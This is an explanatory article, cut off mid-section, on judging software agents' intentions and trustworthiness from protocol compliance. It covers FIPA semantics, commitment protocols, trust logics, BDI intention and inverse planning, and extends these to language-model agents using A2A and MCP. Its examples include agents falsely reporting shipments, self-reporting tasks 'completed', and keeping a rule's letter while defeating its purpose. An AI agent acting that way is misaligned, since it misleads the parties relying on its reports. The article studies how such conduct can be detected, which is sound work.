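# Judging an agent's intentions and trustworthiness from how it follows protocols, within one multi-agent system and across systems

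## Open multi-agent systems, protocols and trust

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that share an environment and can affect what the others do or know. An agent is usually a computer program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, but it can also be a person or a robot. Many multi-agent systems have a single owner, who builds every agent and can inspect how any of them works. In an open multi-agent system, agents that belong to different parties enter and leave, and the system's operator does not control how those parties build them. The usual example is an electronic marketplace, but peer-to-peer networks and shared computing grids are also open.

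Anyone who deals with a stranger's agent in an open multi-agent system wants to know what it intends, meaning the goal it has settled on and acts to bring about, and whether it will keep its word. Often the only evidence is how the agent has behaved under the rules, such as whether it bid in turn, delivered what it sold and paid. Judging an agent on that evidence is difficult within one system, and more difficult when the same agent appears in a second system, where the rules and the rewards for breaking them differ.

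### What makes a system open

In *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, Artikis, Sergot and Pitt treat a multi-agent system as open if its members' internal architectures are not publicly known, its members need not share a measure of a good outcome, and nobody can predict how they will behave and interact.

Because of the first condition, an observer cannot directly inspect an agent's mental state (its beliefs and goals, in whatever form the program stores them) and can only infer it. Under the second condition, members may break the rules, sometimes on purpose, when the rules conflict with their own goals. Artikis and colleagues adopt an earlier distinction between inadvertent and malicious violations, but the two can look the same to an observer. If a parcel never arrives, the buyer cannot tell from that alone whether the seller's software crashed or the seller never meant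 to send it.

*Trust in multi-agent systems*, a survey by Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), adds some features that affect how strangers treat each other. Because the agents represent different stakeholders, the most plausible assumption is that each agent's designer built it to maximise its own payoff. The agents also differ in ability, so several may offer the same service at different speeds or levels of quality. And since they can join and leave at any time, an agent can escape its past record. In the survey's example, a seller supplies poor goods, leaves as soon as it has the money, and later rejoins under a new identity with no record of what it did.

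The observer (the agent that draws the inference) therefore has little to go on except the observed agent's behaviour. It cannot read the other agent's code. It can ask, but the answer is also behaviour to interpret, and may be false if the other agent gains from lying. It can consult reputation, but this consists of second-hand reports of past conduct from agents with interests of their own. Limits on computing power and bandwidth further restrict what the observer can learn. For these reasons, Ramchurn and colleagues consider perfect information about a partner's properties, strategies and interests usually impossible in practice.

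### Protocols

Behaviour in an open system is more structured than behaviour in general because it takes place under a protocol. The rules of a protocol specify which messages and actions the system allows or requires, from whom, and when. Compliance means acting as the protocol requires, as far as the record of messages and actions shows.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body for agent software, published a family of protocols that spell out such rules. One of them, a version of the Contract Net protocol with several rounds of bidding (FIPA, 2002), can be used for sales. The buyer sends a call for proposals to several sellers, and each may reply with a proposal or a refusal before a deadline. The buyer then accepts one or more proposals and rejects the rest, or sends a revised call to some of the sellers in the hope of a better offer. A seller whose proposal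 the buyer has accepted ends the exchange by reporting either that it has done the job or that it has failed.

That sequence has no payment step, so a market that adopts it has to add one, and can do so at more than one point.

The same standards cover the English auction, in which bidders openly raise the price until nobody will go higher. Vidal's *English Auction IP* describes this auction as a sequence of typed messages. Each bid is a proposal, which the auctioneer explicitly accepts or rejects because the bidding agents need to know its status. After the bidding, the auctioneer typically starts a separate exchange by asking the winner to complete the transaction. Under the FIPA rules for requests, the recipient may agree or refuse, and one that agrees may still report failure. A winning bidder could therefore back out without sending any message out of order, unless the auction house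 adds a rule that makes bids binding.

Protocols of this kind also produce records. FIPA requires the agent that starts an exchange to give it a unique identifier, and every participant must tag its messages with that identifier. One stated purpose is to let an agent reason over past conversations. An observer with access to these records can reconstruct who offered what, who accepted, and who reported the job done, but the records may not show the quality of what was delivered.

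### Trust and the opportunity to defect

Ramchurn and colleagues define trust as a belief that the other party will do what it says it will, or will reciprocate for the good of both, "given an opportunity to defect to get higher payoffs". They adapt this from the economist Partha Dasgupta and acknowledge that many other definitions exist. In this literature, to defect is to stop cooperating for one's own gain, for example by delivering late, sending inferior goods, or keeping the goods without paying.

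The last clause of the definition matters most, because it limits trust to cases where the other party could break its word and would gain by doing so. Suppose that an auction server discards every bid below the current price before it reaches the auctioneer. The auctioneer may then go a thousand rounds without receiving such a bid from a particular bidder, but this takes no trust in the sense of the definition, because the bidder never had the opportunity to get one through. Opportunity without gain is not enough either. A seller is free to destroy its own stock, but a buyer who expects it not to is hardly trusting it, since the seller would gain nothing.

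Whether an agent gains by cheating depends on more than the single deal. A seller that cheats a buyer keeps the price of the goods but may lose that buyer's later business, and Ramchurn and colleagues assume that two partners who cooperate do better in the long run than two who do not. That holds for a seller that expects to stay, but one that plans to leave soon, or that can return under another name, has much less to lose. Cheating can therefore be a bad choice for one seller and a good one for another in the same market, and an observer seldom knows which kind of seller it is facing.

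Trust also differs from trustworthiness. Trust is the observer's belief about an agent, while trustworthiness is the agent's own tendency to keep its commitments even when it would gain by breaking them. The observer may be wrong, trusting a skilled swindler or withholding trust from an honest newcomer.

### Beliefs about partners and rules that bind them

An agent that must deal with strangers can protect itself by learning about them or by relying on the rules, and Ramchurn and colleagues organise their survey around this division. Individual-level trust is an agent's beliefs about how honest or cooperative a particular partner is. The agent can form these beliefs from its own dealings with the partner, from the reports of others, or by reasoning about the partner's motives. On motives, the survey draws on Castelfranchi and Falcone, who hold that before delegating a task, an agent should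 ask whether the other agent is able to do it, intends to do it, will stick to that intention, and has motives for helping that will outweigh its motives against.

System-level trust comes from the rules of the encounter, which force participants to behave well whatever they are like. The best-known example is the Vickrey auction, in which bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If an item is worth 100 to a bidder and the highest rival bid is 80, any bid above 80 wins and costs 80. Bidding 90 instead of 100 therefore saves nothing, and bidding 70 loses an item the bidder could have bought at a profit of 20. If the highest rival bid is 110, bidding 120 wins the item at a loss of 10. Whatever the others do, the bidder can do no better than to bid 100. The auctioneer can therefore count on truthful bids without knowing anything about the bidders'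 characters, provided they do not collude.

An auction protocol protects only some parties, and only against some kinds of dishonesty. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, and bidders cannot see one another's bids. An auctioneer that holds bids of 100 and 80 can therefore claim that the second was 99 and charge the winner 19 too much. This fraud is impossible in an English auction because the bids are public, but bidders no longer have to reveal what the item is worth to them, since they need only bid slightly above the last bid. Ramchurn and colleagues observe that bidders can to some extent trust the English auction, while an auctioneer who wants to learn their true valuations cannot. Anyone who describes an agent as well behaved in an auction therefore has to specify the type of auction and the agent's role in it.

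A system can also publish ratings, so that an agent caught lying loses future business, though this restrains the agent only until it leaves. It can ask newcomers for references from a party it already trusts. Ramchurn and colleagues regard the individual and system levels of trust as complementary, because rules that guarantee good conduct often make a system less efficient, and without that guarantee participants have to rely on what they believe about each other.

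The survey describes agents under system-level trust as "forced to be trustworthy", which blurs the difference between being trustworthy and behaving that way. An agent under compulsion behaves as a trustworthy agent would, but it may have no tendency to keep its word when it would gain by breaking it. Its good conduct may come from its own disposition, from the incentives the system supplies, or from both, and the record of its conduct does not separate the two.

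### Language-model agents across organisations

Open multi-agent systems were largely a research subject for most of the time since these definitions appeared. Agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have now made the problem practical. Two protocols carry much of the traffic. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects an agent to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents find one another, delegate tasks and return results. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back A2A, its first stable version appeared in March 2026, and companies already use it in supply chains, financial services and mobile phones. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending it to commerce, where shopping agents and merchant agents exchange messages from product search to fulfilment. The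 foundation hosts A2A and therefore has an interest in presenting it favourably.

Actual use is more limited than the list of backers suggests. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies in several industries and found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in mid-2026. Most customer-facing agents had narrow tasks and strict limits. They still expect more dealings across company boundaries, and they sort deployments by how much governance the parties share. One risk they list at these boundaries is "cross-organisational opacity", meaning that a company cannot inspect the design, configuration or running state of the other side's agent, and each side keeps its own logs. This is the first condition of Artikis and colleagues in a commercial setting.

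The new protocols do little to reduce that opacity. When one agent hands a task to another company's agent over A2A, the protocol does not describe what the second agent does inside its own process, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains in a worked example. Each agent publishes a card that lists its abilities and how to reach it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that these cards are an agent's claims about itself and raises the question of who vouches for them. The latest version of A2A supports signed cards. A signature helps establish whose card it is, but it is no evidence that the agent will do what the card promises. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) makes the more general point that both protocols specify how agents communicate but leave the question of whether to trust them to the applications built on top.

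Reid and colleagues use words such as "planning" and "negotiating" to describe patterns of behaviour and their effects, without claiming that anything like human intent lies behind them. A buyer can interpret statements about what such an agent "intends" in the same way, because the buyer needs to predict what the agent will do.

### Two markets

Agents buy and sell goods in two hypothetical open markets. In Market A, the buyer pays the market's operator, who holds the money until the goods arrive and then releases it to the seller. In Market B, the buyer pays the seller in advance. The markets are otherwise the same, including their calls for proposals and the form of the offers.

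A seller has made ten sales in Market A and delivered every time. It now offers its goods in Market B, where a buyer who has never dealt with it can see this record. We assume that the record is genuine and that the seller is still the same program with the same owner. Market A is the source system, where others observed the seller, and Market B is the target system, where the buyer has to predict what the seller will do. Transfer means using evidence from the source system to improve predictions in the target system.

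Market A's payment rule provides system-level trust about delivery, because a seller that ships nothing receives nothing. Market B has no such rule, so a seller there can ship nothing and keep the money, and the buyer has only its beliefs about that particular seller to rely on. Ten deliveries in Market A could come from a seller that keeps its promises wherever it trades or from one that delivered only to get paid, and the buyer can't tell which from the record.

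Early formal work on open systems did not analyse this kind of case. Artikis and colleagues expected that agents would come to belong to several societies at once, but assumed a single society to simplify their analysis. More recent writing on delegation between AI agents comes closer. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that an agent with a high overall reputation may still fall short of the trust that a specific high-stakes task requires. The buyer in Market B needs more exact guidance, because it has to decide how much ten deliveries out of ten should raise its estimate that this seller will ship goods after being paid.

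## What it means to follow a protocol

An agent can comply with a protocol by sending messages in the right format, by sending them in an allowed order, by meeting the conditions attached to each message (such as believing what it asserts), or by keeping the commitments its messages create. The buyer in Market B has to know which kind of compliance the seller's ten deliveries represent before it can weigh them, because a swindler can also send well-formed messages in the right order.

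### Format and order

A message is well formed if it has the required fields, filled in as the standard prescribes. A FIPA message must include its type, and most also include a sender, a receiver and some content. An observer can check the format from the message alone, and Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, dismisses the task as trivial. The observer learns little about the agent from this check, because a well-formed message mostly shows that the programmer used a working software library.

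The messages a protocol allows next depend on what the parties have already sent. In *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems*, Lillis (2012) represents protocols as finite state machines, which list the states a conversation can be in and the messages that move it from each state to another. In the Contract Net protocol, for example, only a seller's proposal leads to a state in which the buyer may accept. An observer with a complete log can replay it through the machine and flag any message that the current state does not allow.

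This check can still go wrong. A proposal that a seller sent just before the deadline may reach the buyer just after it, so their logs differ on whether it was late. The rules may also be unclear. Paurobally, Cunningham and Jennings write in *A Formal Framework for Agent Interaction Semantics* that published interaction protocols tend to be ambiguous and incomplete. If so, an apparent breach may only reflect a different reading of the standard. Even when the log shows no breach, the messages may be false. A seller can report, in the right format and at the right time, that it has shipped goods when it hasn't.

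### Beliefs and intentions as conditions on messages

The designers of the early agent communication languages wanted messages to have a fixed meaning as well as a fixed form. They borrowed from speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats asserting, asking and promising as kinds of action. In KQML (the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), each message has a label such as "tell" or "ask", and an agent that sends a "tell" message is reporting what its own knowledge base holds. FIPA went further and defined its message types in a logic of belief and intention. Researchers call such definitions mentalistic.

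The central FIPA message is "inform". An agent i that informs an agent j of a proposition p must satisfy this precondition:

B_i p ∧ ¬B_i (Bif_j p ∨ Uif_j p)

Here B_i p means that i believes p. Bif_j p means that j believes either p or its opposite, and Uif_j p means that j leans one way or the other without being sure. The sender must therefore believe what it asserts, and must not think that the receiver already has a view on it. The intended effect is that the receiver comes to believe p (B_j p), though it does not have to.

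FIPA (2002) defines a library of 22 message types and builds others out of "inform". To "agree" to do something is to inform the other party that one intends to do it once a stated condition holds. An agent that implements "agree", or any other message in the library, must use it as defined.

Suppose a buyer asks a seller to ship a camera on payment, and the seller agrees. If the seller meant to ship when it replied but changed its mind once it had the money, it met the condition on "agree". If it never meant to ship and shipped only to avoid a complaint, it broke the condition, even though the buyer got the camera. The definition covers only the sender's state of mind when it sends the message, not what it does later.

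The conditions can also be too strict for ordinary business. A seller that repeats an agreed price to close a deal violates the precondition on "inform", because it believes the buyer already knows the price.

### The verification objection

In the late 1990s, the computer scientists Munindar Singh and Michael Wooldridge objected that outsiders cannot tell whether an agent meets conditions of this kind. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh (1999) argues that definitions based on mental states do not suit most multi-agent applications, because nobody can determine in a uniform way what independently built agents believe and intend.

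The objection starts from the premise that a standard should let someone establish which party broke the rules when an exchange breaks down. Suppose a seller informs a buyer that a camera is in stock, and it is not. Whether the seller broke the rule for "inform" depends on whether it believed what it sent. One could stipulate that a program believes whatever it stores under the heading "beliefs", but most programs have no such store, and two programs with identical stores can act differently because the rest of their code differs. Without a stipulation, an observer can attribute any belief that fits the program's behaviour. The answer then depends on how the designer describes the program, and a designer can describe any program as sincere.

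Access to the code would therefore not be enough. Wooldridge treats the problem as program verification, which here means determining whether a program respects a language's defined meanings whenever it communicates. He considered this impossible for FIPA's language at the time, because nobody understood how to attribute the kind of mental states FIPA uses to programs.

Wooldridge proposed replacing belief with a notion of knowledge defined by the states of the program. An agent's local state consists of its position in its program and the values of its variables. Two states of the whole system are indistinguishable to the agent if its local state is the same in both, and the agent knows p if p is true in every state it cannot distinguish from the actual one. Suppose a seller's program sets a variable to 1 exactly when there is a camera in the warehouse. Whenever the variable is 1, the seller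 knows that it has a camera. If the warehouse scanner sometimes misfires, the variable can be 1 when the shelf is empty, so the seller no longer knows that it has a camera, even when the camera is there. In Wooldridge's communication language, an agent may inform others only of what it knows in this sense, so a false statement is always a breach, whatever its cause.

Huget and Wooldridge (2004) showed how to automate such checks by model checking, a technique for verifying that a system with finitely many states satisfies a logical specification. These methods provide a definite way to test a program against the meanings of its messages, which FIPA's language lacked. But they require access to the program, which an observer in an open system does not have.

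Mentalistic definitions are still reasonable to defend, because they do not prescribe how an agent must work inside, so designers can use them as a guide for many kinds of program. They also cause less trouble where agents share an owner or a goal. Singh (2018) notes in the course slides *Service-Oriented Computing* that the artificial-intelligence approaches to communication that emphasise mental concepts assume cooperative settings. Paurobally and colleagues find FIPA's definitions complicated and contentious, but they keep belief and intention in their own proposal and combine them with a logic of actions.

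Belief-based accounts also have the advantage of separating a lie from a mistake. The difference matters to the buyer who was told that the camera was in stock, because a mistaken seller may correct its stock list while a dishonest one will do the same thing again. Courts face a similar difficulty in fraud cases, where they must infer intent from indirect evidence. The verification objection is strong against using belief to test whether a single message conforms to a standard, but it does not rule out learning about an agent's beliefs or intentions from a longer record.

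### Commitments and the course of a sale

The main alternative defines messages by their public consequences. *Commitments for MAS*, a retrospective on this work, distinguishes a psychological commitment, which is internal to an agent, from a social commitment, which one agent (the debtor) has towards another (the creditor). The usual notation for a social commitment is

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

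In a commitment, one agent (the debtor) commits to another (the creditor) to bring about a result if a condition holds. A commitment protocol specifies how each message creates or changes such commitments.

Suppose a seller offers a camera for 50, to be paid by noon on Friday, and promises delivery within a week of payment. The offer creates the commitment C(seller, buyer, 50 paid by Friday noon, camera delivered within a week). The table shows what can happen next, according to the life cycle in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*.

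| Event | State of the seller's commitment |
|---|---|
| The seller makes the offer | Conditional: the seller owes nothing yet |
| Friday noon passes without payment | Expired |
| The seller withdraws the offer before payment | Terminated |
| The buyer pays on Thursday | Detached: the seller now owes delivery unconditionally |
| The camera arrives on Monday | Satisfied, or discharged |
| The buyer releases the seller from the deal | Terminated |
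| A week passes without delivery, or the seller cancels after payment | Violated |

The seller can also delegate the delivery to another merchant. *Service-Oriented Computing* (Singh, 2019) describes a version of delegation in which the original debtor, here the seller, remains ultimately responsible, so the buyer can still hold the seller to account if the other merchant fails to deliver.

To check this kind of compliance, an observer needs to know about the offer, the payment and the delivery, but not what the seller intended. Assertions can be checked in the same way. Singh's *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* distinguishes practical commitments, to bring something about, from dialectical commitments, in which an agent takes a position on a supposed fact. A seller that describes a camera as new makes a dialectical commitment, and the buyer can check the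 description against the camera that arrives. A protocol can also replace a requirement to be sincere with one that buyers can observe being met or broken. For example, it might require a seller to quote every buyer the same price within a given hour, which buyers can check by comparing their quotes.

Commitment protocols also allow changes of order that a finite state machine would reject. For example, a seller may ship to a regular customer before payment arrives. A state machine that requires payment first would flag this as a breach, but under the commitment the seller has met its obligation early.

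The method still depends on someone observing the relevant events, and the message log may not contain them. A courier's scan can show that a parcel arrived, but not that it held a working camera. The notation also omits what the seller stood to gain or lose. The same offer creates the same commitment to deliver in Market A, where the operator holds the buyer's money, and in Market B, where the seller already has it, so ten discharged commitments look identical in the two markets.

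### How trust relates to commitments

Singh (2011), in *Trust as Dependence*, gives trust a similar form. T_x,y(r, u) means that x trusts y to bring about u if r holds. A buyer in Market B who pays in advance trusts the seller to deliver if paid, written T_buyer,seller(paid, delivered), which mirrors the seller's commitment to deliver. Neither the trust nor the commitment implies the other by definition, since a buyer can rely on something that nobody promised or ignore a promise that the seller did make. Singh connects the two through a set of postulates.

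Under Singh's exposure postulate, a creditor trusts an agent to keep any commitment the agent has made to it. Under the converse, transient alignment, whenever one agent trusts another for something, the other has committed to it. Transient alignment fails if, for example, a camera buyer counts on gift wrapping that the seller never offered. If the camera arrives in plain paper, the buyer's trust was misplaced, but Singh points out that a trustee that never committed cannot be faulted for non-compliance. An observer who reads complaints about a seller should therefore ask what the seller had promised.

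A pair of further postulates separates good results from steadfastness. Trust is well placed if the expected result actually comes about, and the formula is

T_x,y(true, u) → R u

where R means "on the course that events really take". The result may come about by luck. The stronger condition, whole-hearted alignment, is

T_x,y(s, v) → R(s → (C_y,x(s, v) U v))

where U means "until". Once the condition s holds, the trustee has a commitment to bring about v and keeps it until v is achieved. Suppose a seller takes payment, cancels the order on Tuesday, and ships on Wednesday because its owner intervenes. The buyer's trust was well placed, since the camera arrived, but the seller did not stay committed throughout. If the cancellation left no trace, a record of deliveries would not reveal the difference.

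The logic also covers how trust changes. A buyer who has not paid has no reason to lower its trust when no camera arrives, because it has not yet tested the seller. Once the buyer has paid, it trusts the seller less if the camera doesn't arrive and may trust the seller more if it does. Singh leaves the size of these changes to each application. He compares his postulates to the rules of Bayesian inference, which constrain what an agent may believe but don't supply the beliefs. The buyer in Market B therefore can't use the postulates to work out how much ten deliveries should raise its trust.

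Singh's notion of trust is also broader than that of Ramchurn and colleagues, since it does not require that the trustee could gain by defecting. A buyer in Market A who expects delivery counts as trusting the seller, even though the operator holds the money. Singh recognises that the surrounding rules matter. In his main example, a driver chooses a mechanic from several that the insurer has approved. The driver may rely on that mechanic more because the insurer has committed to put failed repairs right. He argues that trust becomes more important when the arrangement is less regimented, and more important still when the driver can go to any mechanic.

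### Regimented rules, enforced rules and rules left to the agent

A system regiments a rule if it makes breaking the rule impossible. It enforces a rule if agents can break it but risk detection and punishment. If it does neither, it leaves compliance to the agent.

One market can combine all of these. In Market A, the system regiments the rule that the seller cannot take the buyer's money before delivering, because the operator holds the money until then. The seller can still choose not to ship, but then it isn't paid, and the operator could also fine or expel it. If nobody inspects the packing, the seller may be left to decide how carefully to pack the camera. Market B has no penalties and doesn't hold the buyer's money, so delivery itself is left to the seller.

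A system can regiment only what it controls. A message server can reject messages that are malformed or sent out of turn, and a platform that holds funds can make payment automatic. No server can make a physical parcel arrive, and an operator without access to a program's workings cannot ensure that the program believes what it asserts. Enforcement requires detection, so an operator that cannot verify beliefs cannot reliably punish insincerity either. It can, however, punish breaches of an observable substitute, such as the rule about equal quotes.

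Correct format and order are therefore the easiest kinds of compliance to check and to enforce by blocking violations. A perfect record on them may reflect the server's filters more than the agent.

### The letter of a rule and its purpose

An agent can also keep a rule while defeating its purpose. Suppose a protocol requires sellers to answer every request for a price, so that buyers can compare offers. A seller that does not want small orders can quote a price of a million for each one, which answers the request but gives the buyer nothing useful to compare. In a commitment protocol, the wording of the condition and result determines what counts as compliance. If the result is "parcel delivered", a seller that posts an empty box has discharged its commitment.

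The designers can make the letter of the protocol cover more of its purpose by rewriting the result as "working camera of the advertised model delivered". This closes the loophole only if someone can check the result, perhaps by having an inspector open the box, which adds cost. Every description will still leave something out, such as whether the camera will last a month.

An agent can also violate a commitment in order to protect the other party. For example, a seller may discover after payment that the camera's battery can catch fire, cancel the order and return the money. Under the life cycle above, the seller has violated its commitment unless the buyer releases it. A protocol can provide for this case with a second commitment, under which the seller refunds the price if it cannot deliver safely. An observer who counts only violations would rate this seller lower than the one with the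 empty boxes. To avoid that, the observer has to know the rule's purpose, and often needs evidence from outside the log.

### What A2A and MCP cover

The protocols now in use between language-model agents define less than FIPA's did. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and A2A both set the format of messages and some of their order, though MCP is moving away from setting order. According to *The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026), MCP's 2026 revision removes connection state, so any copy of a server can handle any request. Each request then depends less on earlier messages, which leaves an observer fewer rules about order to check.

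A2A tracks the progress of a task with labels such as "working", "completed" and "failed". The agent that took on the task acts as the server and keeps this state, so that a client can disconnect and return later. The label "completed" is therefore a report by the same agent whose conduct is being judged. A correct A2A exchange shows that the agent used the label where the protocol allows it, but the client still has to examine the result to learn whether the work was done.

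Neither protocol brings back FIPA's conditions on belief and intention or provides a general account of the commitments that a message creates. Liu sees a missing layer of governance above both standards and proposes a protocol for it, in which each party records commitments in its own ledger and both parties must sign important changes. The proposal is still largely a design, since the working implementation covers only a single owner's agents. Liu also reports that other researchers are connecting commitment protocols to A2A.

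The sources differ on why FIPA's more ambitious approach failed. Liu blames definitions based on mental states that could not be verified, along with the burden of shared vocabularies and a poor fit with the Web. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, argue that it failed mainly because agents could not reason well enough to make complex standards worth adopting. If they are right, more capable agents could make richer protocols worthwhile again, but agents' beliefs would still be hard to verify.

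Petrova and colleagues also describe how interpretation has moved from the agent platform, to annotated data, to the language model itself. This makes communication more flexible but commitments harder to identify. For example, a seller's agent might reply over A2A, "We should be able to get that to you by Friday." One model might interpret this as a promise and another as a forecast. Unless the two companies have agreed in advance which replies count as commitments, they cannot tell from a complete log of correctly formatted messages whether a seller that delivers on Monday has broken one.

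## What permitted moves reveal about intentions

A log can show that an agent broke no rules without showing what it was trying to achieve. Suppose an agent asks every camera seller for a price, as the rules allow, and then rejects all the offers. It may have wanted a camera and found the prices too high, or it may work for a rival seller that wants to learn competitors' prices. The messages are the same either way. A seller that knows the rules can still learn something about the agent's goal, because the rules determine what else the agent could have done.

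### What an intention is

Research on agents usually takes its account of intention from the philosopher Michael Bratman. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) treats intentions as parts of the plans people use to coordinate what they do over time, and denies that they reduce to desires and beliefs. A person can settle on one of two options even when their desires and beliefs favor neither. Intentions also have to be compatible in a way that desires do not. Someone can reasonably want to play basketball and finish a paper today, knowing there is time for only one, but it would be irrational to intend both.

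Computer scientists turned this account into a design for programs, the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes a program's beliefs as its information about its environment, its desires as its objectives and their priorities, and its intentions as the course of action it has currently chosen. Its example is an air-traffic system that has to land one aircraft at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while using the runway as fully as possible. If the system replanned whenever the wind changed, it would use up time it needed for acting, but if it never reconsidered, it would follow plans that no longer worked. Storing the chosen plan as an intention lets the system reconsider only when something important changes.

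Agents differ in how readily they give up an intention. Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* makes the conditions for dropping a goal part of its theory. Rao and Georgeff distinguish three kinds of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps its intention however its beliefs or desires change, a single-minded agent may drop it when its beliefs change, and an open-minded agent may also drop it when its desires change. Suppose a seller has agreed to ship a camera for 50 and then receives an offer of 70. A single-minded seller still ships to the first buyer, since the new offer doesn't make that impossible. An open-minded seller may decide it would rather have the extra 20, even if it too intended to ship to the first buyer when it agreed.

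Intention therefore differs from preference, because the single-minded seller may prefer the 70 and still intend to ship for 50. It also differs from an observer's prediction. A buyer in Market A can predict delivery from the payment rule alone, and a seller that intends to deliver can still fail if the courier loses the parcel.

Having a harmful intention is also different from being untrustworthy. A company's agent might buy up every battery of a certain type so that a competitor can't get any. If it follows the market's rules and pays on time, it keeps all its commitments, even though its aim is hostile. Conversely, the seller that cancelled the sale of a dangerous camera had a good aim but broke its commitment.

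The battery case is hard to judge because a manufacturer that simply needed the batteries would also deprive the competitor of them, foreseeing the harm without intending it. Theorists of belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents want a logic in which an agent can expect a consequence without intending it, and *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* argues that Cohen and Levesque's logic does not solve every form of this side-effect problem. An observer may be able to tell the two cases apart later if the competitor finds another supplier. A manufacturer that needed the batteries would keep buying them, while one that bought them only to cause a shortage would have no reason to continue.

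An observer can misjudge what an agent intends even from what it deliberately tries to do. Bratman imagines a player who aims at targets in two video games at once, knowing that the machines shut down if he is about to hit both targets. Trying for both is sensible because it improves his chance of hitting one. But intending to hit each would be irrational, so Bratman concludes that the player does not have both intentions. Similarly, an agent that bids for a camera in two auctions may want only one camera.

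### Which beliefs about a partner a record can support

*Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) analyses trust as a set of beliefs about a partner's mind and circumstances. Ramchurn and colleagues summarise the essential ones as beliefs about competence, willingness, persistence and motivation. A protocol record supports some of these beliefs much better than others.

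An agent's record is best as evidence of competence. A seller that has delivered ten cameras was able to obtain and ship them, at least in that quantity and under those conditions. If it passed every order to another merchant, the record shows only that it could find a supplier.

A delivery usually shows that the seller intended to ship that order, but the buyer needs to know whether the seller is willing to ship the next one. The most direct evidence is the seller's message agreeing to do so, but the buyer cannot check whether the message is sincere.

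A partner's record is evidence that it persists in its intentions only if something happened that might have changed its mind. If the going price of the camera rose from 50 to 70 between the agreement and the shipment, and the seller shipped anyway, it kept to its intention under some pressure. Ten sales at steady prices don't test this. An observer needs dated messages and market prices to see whether the price rose before the seller shipped.

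Claims about a partner's motivation are the hardest to support, because its record tests them only when its motives for helping conflict with its other motives. Market A's payment rule removes that conflict over delivery, so the ten deliveries there don't test the partner's motivation.

Castelfranchi and Falcone also propose a way to combine such beliefs into a degree of trust:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × intention × persistence

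The four factors are the strengths, from 0 to 1, of the truster's beliefs that the partner has the opportunity to do the task, is able to do it, intends to do it, and will persist. Suppose a buyer is 0.9 sure of a seller's ability, intention and persistence, but only 0.6 sure of its opportunity because of a courier strike. The degree of trust is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.44. The result is the same if the courier is reliable and the buyer is only 0.6 sure of the seller's intention. The buyer can get around the strike by arranging another courier, but that won't help if the seller doesn't intend to ship. Castelfranchi and Falcone use such differences to argue that a single probability of success leaves out information a truster needs.

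The formula treats the factors as independent, but they probably aren't, since a seller that struggles to find a camera is also more likely to give up. The formula has no separate factor for motivation, so a buyer has to take it into account when estimating intention and persistence.

### Working back from moves to goals

An agent that plans starts from a goal and works out which moves will achieve it. An observer can reverse the process by asking which goals would have led to the moves it saw. This is inverse planning, and its Bayesian form is

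P(goal | moves, rules) ∝ P(moves | goal, rules) × P(goal)

The left-hand side is the probability that the agent has a certain goal, given its moves and the rules. On the right, P(goal) is the probability the observer gave that goal before seeing the moves, and P(moves | goal, rules) is the probability that an agent with that goal would make those moves under those rules. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every goal it considers, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

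Suppose the agent that asked for camera prices comes from a population in which half are buyers and half are scouts for rival sellers. Both have to ask for prices, so the request leaves the probabilities at one half each. A seller then offers the agent a camera well below the usual price. The rules allow it to accept or reject the offer, but suppose a buyer would accept 80% of the time and a scout 10% of the time. The probability that the agent is a scout and rejects the offer is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the probability that it is a buyer and rejects is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. If it rejects, the probability that it is a scout therefore rises to 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. If it accepts, the probability that it is a buyer rises to 0.40/0.45, or about 89%.

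Now suppose the market obliges anyone who asks for prices to accept the lowest offer. Buyers and scouts that ask will both accept with probability 1, so acceptance doesn't help an observer tell them apart. But a scout now has to buy a camera every time it wants to see prices, so fewer scouts will ask. The request therefore becomes evidence that the agent is a buyer, which an observer that looked only at acceptances would miss.

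This is also a reason to be careful with P(goal). The formula assumes that the rules do not affect which agents take part. If the rules attract scouts or drive them away, the observer should set P(goal) using the proportion of scouts in that market.

A move reveals most about an agent's goals when the rules also allowed an alternative that an agent with some other plausible goal would have strongly preferred. It reveals nothing about those goals if it was the only move allowed, or if no agent with a plausible goal would have preferred any of the alternatives, as when a seller could have destroyed its own stock.

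*Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) describes a trust game with a choice of this kind. Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, the combined 15 dollars become 40, and Bob either shares them equally or keeps them all. If she withholds her money, Bob has nothing to decide, so she learns nothing about him. If she invests and he shares, he gives up 20 dollars, which is strong evidence that he wants something besides money from this game. Alice still does not know whether he cares about fairness, for example, or hopes that she will invest again, though she can rule out the second motive if she knows that they will never meet again.

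Huang and colleagues formalize Castelfranchi and Falcone's ideas about competence and willingness in a logic of probability and time. In their system, Alice's beliefs about Bob's goals depend partly on a distribution that represents her knowledge of him. This distribution serves the same purpose as P(goal). They prove that no algorithm can check every statement of the full logic, although restricted versions are decidable.

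### Goals and rationality

To use the formula, an observer needs to know how an agent gets from a goal to a move. A common assumption is noisy rationality, under which an agent usually picks the better moves but sometimes errs:

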